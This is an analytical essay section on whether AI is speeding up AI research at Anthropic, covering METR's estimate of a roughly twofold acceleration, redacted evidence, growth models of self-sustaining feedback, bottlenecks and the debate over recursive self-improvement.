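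Improvement does feed on itself here, but only weakly. A kernel that runs 23% faster takes about 19% less time. If this cuts total training time by 1%, the kernel accounted for only about 5% of that time, so eliminating its running time entirely would save no more than about 5%. A model that takes 1% less time to train is also not noticeably better at finding the next saving.

### What Anthropic reports about its own work

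Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes how much of this work the company has handed to its models. By May, Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a few per cent before Claude Code came out in February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

Anthropic regards the eightfold figure as "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because it measures lines of code, not their quality. Coding is also only part of research. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, found that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, all the standard economic models he tried imply from this figure that a researcher's whole output more than doubled. Some of his colleagues disagree, and the new code may not be as concise, since a model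 can write 200 lines where a person would have written 50.

Anthropic also polled 130 people from its research teams in March 2026. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, the company's strongest model at the time, as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower. According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a literal fourfold gain would require AI to be as useful as letting every technical employee work four hours for each hour that passed, in meetings and thinking as well as in coding. Redwood Research considered this very unlikely.

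Better measurements are hard to get. METR found that experienced programmers took 20% longer with the AI tools of early 2025. It then started a new experiment with newer tools, but *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that the results are unreliable. Many programmers declined to take part because they didn't want to do any of their work without AI, and they were probably the ones AI helped most.

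Two of Anthropic's tests measure research skills more directly. In one, Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Mythos Preview about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a 4-times speed-up. The size of the speed-up depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, so Anthropic warns against reading it as a gain in real training. Still, the results show rapid progress from one model to the next. The task suits agents well because they can time every change to see whether it helped.

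The other test measures how well models choose what to try next. Anthropic picked 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had taken a detour. Each model read the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51% of these comparisons and Mythos Preview won 64%.

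These were all moments when the researcher could have chosen better. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20% of the time. The results suggest that the models' advice is improving, but they don't show that researchers should follow it, because nobody knows during a session which kind of moment it is.

Anthropic has also let agents run a whole research project on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two researchers spent a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 combined hours, using about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

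### METR's estimate of the speed-up

All this is good evidence that AI does much of the work at Anthropic, but more work does not necessarily produce better models sooner. Anthropic invited METR to examine whether the extra work had done so. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training, staff numbers and the use of AI. The data covered both released and unreleased models, although Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to those models or to Anthropic's systems.

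METR took no payment, but Anthropic provided its models for free. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR is funded by donations and has similar arrangements with other companies.

METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores into one number. METR's estimates of the pace, as a multiple of the earlier one, were:

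| Basis of the estimate | Pace |
|---|---|
| Overall judgement | About 2, with 1.3 or 3 also plausible |
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| AECI, across other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| AECI, with models from all developers | 1.4 |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If the first explanation is right, 1.9 overstates the speed-up.

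METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If that is right and the current pace is exactly twice the old one, Anthropic would be improving its models at 1.2 times the old pace without AI's help. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change, but it thinks factors other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025.

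Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the information could help other developers move faster. METR kept the right to disclose when a finding depended on something Anthropic had removed. It also warns that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's are very unsure how to combine it.

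The removals affect the 80% figure most. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, observes that Anthropic removed METR's reasons for crediting AI, among other things. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the full version. Readers can debate the benchmark trend, but they have to take the explanation for it largely on trust.

### The August risk report

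On the same day, METR responded to Anthropic's August risk report with its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agrees that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thinks it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares what Anthropic told the public with what it told METR. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, though it added that the true factor might plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private figures and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative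 than "less than two".

The difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty, which runs from 1.3 to 3. But 2 matters because, according to Cotra, Anthropic's policy sets the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" at twice the fastest rate of progress the company sustained before AI contributed much, if automation is a plausible cause. Anthropic wrote in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has.

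METR had once before accepted Anthropic's conclusion but criticised its evidence. In May, METR (2026) agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic's case rested partly on a small staff survey in which it had counted one missing answer as a "no", and METR based its agreement on other evidence.

### Other explanations

Anthropic's models may have started improving faster for a reason that has little to do with AI doing research. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out that the rate of improvement of OpenAI's models roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning. Nobody credited coding agents at the time, because they were still too weak. Anthropic's rate doubled about a year later, and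 it may have got the same benefit from the same kind of training.

This would help explain why METR finds a smaller speed-up when it includes every developer. It also fits METR's view that other factors mattered in late 2025, but it doesn't rule out a large contribution from AI since then.

Another possibility is a one-time jump. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redrew METR's graph in several ways. A jump when Mythos arrived, followed by improvement at 1.63 times the earlier rate, matched the scores quite well, but a jump with no later acceleration did not. So even this more cautious reading leaves a considerable speed-up to explain.

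A better training method would make the line on the graph steeper but still straight. If AI contributes more with each new model, the line should keep bending upwards. One year of noisy scores is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

### When a speed-up would sustain itself

Suppose that Anthropic really is moving twice as fast and that AI is the main cause. Whether the acceleration could continue by itself depends on a race between growing research effort and the growing difficulty of new ideas. Cunningham and colleagues start from a standard model of innovation. Let *A* be algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers can train an equally capable model with half the computing power. Let *R* be research effort, from people and machines together. The growth rate of efficiency is then

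$$\frac{\dot A}{A} = \frac{R^{\lambda}}{A^{\beta}}$$

Here λ measures how much extra effort helps, and β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. In most industries, β has been large enough that steady progress has required more and more researchers.

AI adds a second route. Greater efficiency produces more capable models, and more capable models add to the research effort. If effort grows with efficiency as *R* = *A*ᵏ, the equation becomes

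$$\frac{\dot A}{A} = A^{k\lambda-\beta}$$

The growth rate rises over time only if *k*λ is greater than β, or equivalently if

$$k \times \frac{\lambda}{\beta} > 1$$

If the left side is less than 1, each improvement leads to a smaller one, and progress slows unless the company adds people or computers.

By rough estimates, algorithmic efficiency has about tripled each year, and so have the number of researchers and the computing power for experiments. Efficiency has therefore grown at the same rate as effort, which puts λ/β at about 1. To keep up this pace, effort has to double whenever efficiency doubles.

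To estimate *k*, Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index, the public index on which Anthropic based AECI. Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. Judging by what engineers report, each point has made research about 9% more productive since coding agents appeared. Doubling efficiency therefore raises research effort by about half, which puts *k* at about 0.6. For the loop to sustain itself, effort would have to double, which would require each point to add about 15% instead of 9%. Until then, new staff and chips have to make up the difference.

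Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is probably not self-sustaining yet, though they think it is getting stronger. This conclusion is sensitive to the model's inputs. They also list an estimate that algorithmic efficiency, broadly defined, grows tenfold each year. Using that figure instead of threefold would raise λ/β to about 2.1 and lower the threshold from 15% to about 7%, so the current 9% would already be enough. The threshold could also be higher than 15%. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If total effort is growing faster than the model assumes, each unit of effort is achieving less, which raises the threshold.

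Cotra reasons backwards from METR's estimate to how much AI must be helping. Models improve through both better algorithms and more training compute. If compute growth hasn't changed, doubling the overall pace requires algorithms to improve about two to three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and computing power matter equally, progress varies with the square root of labour:

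$$\text{progress} \propto \sqrt{\text{labour} \times \text{computing power}}$$

Making progress two to three times faster then takes four to nine times the labour. Faster research also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so Cotra estimates that it would currently take around ten times the labour, as if each researcher did ten days' work in a day.

Staff at Anthropic informally report a gain of about 12 times from the company's internal models, which Cotra finds a surprisingly good match for the tenfold gain her argument implies. But people can easily overestimate such gains, so the match is weak support. Anyone who finds a tenfold gain implausible has a reason to doubt that AI doubled the pace, or that labour and computing power matter equally, as the argument assumes.

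### What the slowest part does to the whole

Speeding up most of a job helps less than one might expect. Suppose a research project takes 100 hours, and AI does 80 hours of it ten times as fast. Those 80 hours shrink to 8, but the other 20 still take 20. The project now takes 28 hours, so it runs about 3.6 times as fast:

$$\frac{1}{0.2 + 0.8/10} \approx 3.6$$

Suppose a project used to take 100 hours, and AI has cut 80 of those hours to 8. If AI did its part instantly, the project would still take 20 hours, for a speed-up of 5. Speeding up the other part would now help more. Halving those 20 hours would bring the total to 18 hours and the speed-up to about 5.6. The part that AI doesn't speed up limits the overall gain, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law. Anthropic has already run into this limit, because people cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it.

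Computing power may be a harder limit. A researcher who used to have one good idea a week may now have ten, but if the company's computers can test only three, the other seven have to wait. AI might get around this by choosing better experiments or learning more from small ones. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how far labour can replace computing power, but two versions of their model gave conflicting answers.

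Limits like these can make an acceleration temporary, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Suppose AI is good at improving kernels but not at inventing new kinds of model. If the kernels use half of what the chips can do, AI can at most double their efficiency, after which that source of progress runs out. The acceleration could also be narrow. Models might become much better at optimising training code, which helps to build the next model, without improving as fast at medicine or management.

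According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. A bottleneck would be the most natural reason to expect the speed-up to fade. However, Anthropic removed the analysis behind METR's finding.

### The dispute over what comes next

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that METR's findings did not surprise him. He accepts the doubling as roughly right and stresses that no bottlenecks are visible. He writes that full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away on a simple extrapolation. He accepts that the released models alone could suggest a single jump with Mythos and otherwise no change. But he argues that the scores of unreleased models rule out that reading, since adding the latest ones raised the estimated pace from about 1.7 to 1.9 times the earlier pace.

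Mowshowitz concedes that the estimates may be wrong or that bottlenecks may appear. The extrapolation is the weakest step in his argument. Even if the pace has doubled once, it may not double again, and whether it does depends on numbers that nobody outside the companies can measure well.

In September, Ramez Naam, a technology writer who is usually optimistic about progress, made the opposite case in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026). He agrees that AI helps to build AI and expects very rapid progress by the standards of other technologies. But he argues that companies already need exponentially growing resources to keep up their pace, and that better AI may be necessary just to stop progress from slowing. He calculates that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself.

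Naam cites Cunningham and colleagues' model, but their own estimate is much less pessimistic. Going from 9% to 15% per point requires a loop only about 1.7 times as strong. Naam also argued that there were no signs of runaway acceleration. METR's assessment, published six weeks later, is evidence of acceleration, but not of runaway acceleration.

After METR's report, Naam (2026) returned to the subject in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which uses figures from OpenAI and Google on the tasks their models can complete inside those companies. A task's length is the time it would take a person. At a success rate of 80%, the lengths projected from benchmark scores were 33 times what OpenAI found and 41 times what Google found. The lengths forecast in *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast of an intelligence explosion, were more than 100 times too high for both companies. OpenAI's figure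 also grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

This is a strong objection to forecasts that treat benchmark tasks as ordinary work. It applies less directly to METR's estimate, which is about Anthropic and limited to well-specified tasks. A forecast can also be far too high even while progress is accelerating. But if much of AI research is as messy as the work at OpenAI and Google, the part that AI can't do well may be large, and the arithmetic of the 100-hour project then applies.

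Salvaggio's *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) concentrates on that messy part. He argues that benchmarks favour questions whose answers software can check, and that companies train their models on this same kind of question. Rising scores may therefore not show progress in the other abilities that research requires. He cites an experiment in which agents received the research questions behind conference submissions that had not yet been published. The human researchers then graded the agents' work. The agents could set up and run experiments, but they made poor use of feedback and kept going when an approach had clearly failed.

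Salvaggio also questions the "self" in self-improvement. A model improves only relative to a signal, such as a test score, that stands in for human judgement, and someone has to choose that signal and notice when it stops working. At Anthropic, people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules even for the project that agents carried out alone.

Anthropic replies to this kind of objection that great new ideas are rare in AI. Most progress, it argues, comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again, and Claude is good at this. Even if Claude never learns to choose problems well, each person who can will be able to direct far more work. This is a fair answer to anyone who doubts that AI can speed up research, particularly since much of AI research can be checked by software, which can measure, for example, whether a training program runs faster. It is a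 weaker answer on whether the speed-up can sustain itself, because the work that still needs people would then limit how fast research could go.

Better data would narrow the dispute. Cunningham and colleagues would like companies to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide their research budgets between staff and computing, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. With several years of these figures, researchers could estimate whether each gain in capability brings a larger or smaller gain in research than the last. If the return per point kept rising towards the threshold, Mowshowitz's expectations would look much more reasonable. If it levelled off while spending continued to grow, Naam would have the better case.

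### A company's loop and an agent's loop

A company can improve its models faster and faster without any agent learning from its own work. Suppose a copy of Claude spends an afternoon speeding up a training program at Anthropic. The next morning, another copy starts with an empty context and has no memory of that work. The improvement lasts because an engineer merged the code, and every later training run uses it. The company retains what was learned through its code, records and staff.

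A company also has resources that an agent at work usually lacks. It can run the same experiment 50 times with small changes, while an agent at work often gets only one attempt. It can test a new model on thousands of tasks before replacing the old one. It has researchers who notice when a score no longer measures anything useful, and enough computing power to train a new set of weights. When it releases a better model, every agent that runs on it improves at once, including agents that have made no mistakes they could learn from.

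METR's estimate is therefore not evidence that agents learn well on the job, and the poor transfer of stored lessons is only weak evidence against faster progress at AI companies. But learning on the job and faster AI research could still affect each other. Faster research might produce a model that can learn a job from a week of experience, which today's agents cannot do. Research agents that remembered which experiments had failed would waste less computing power, which may be limiting how much AI can speed up AI research.
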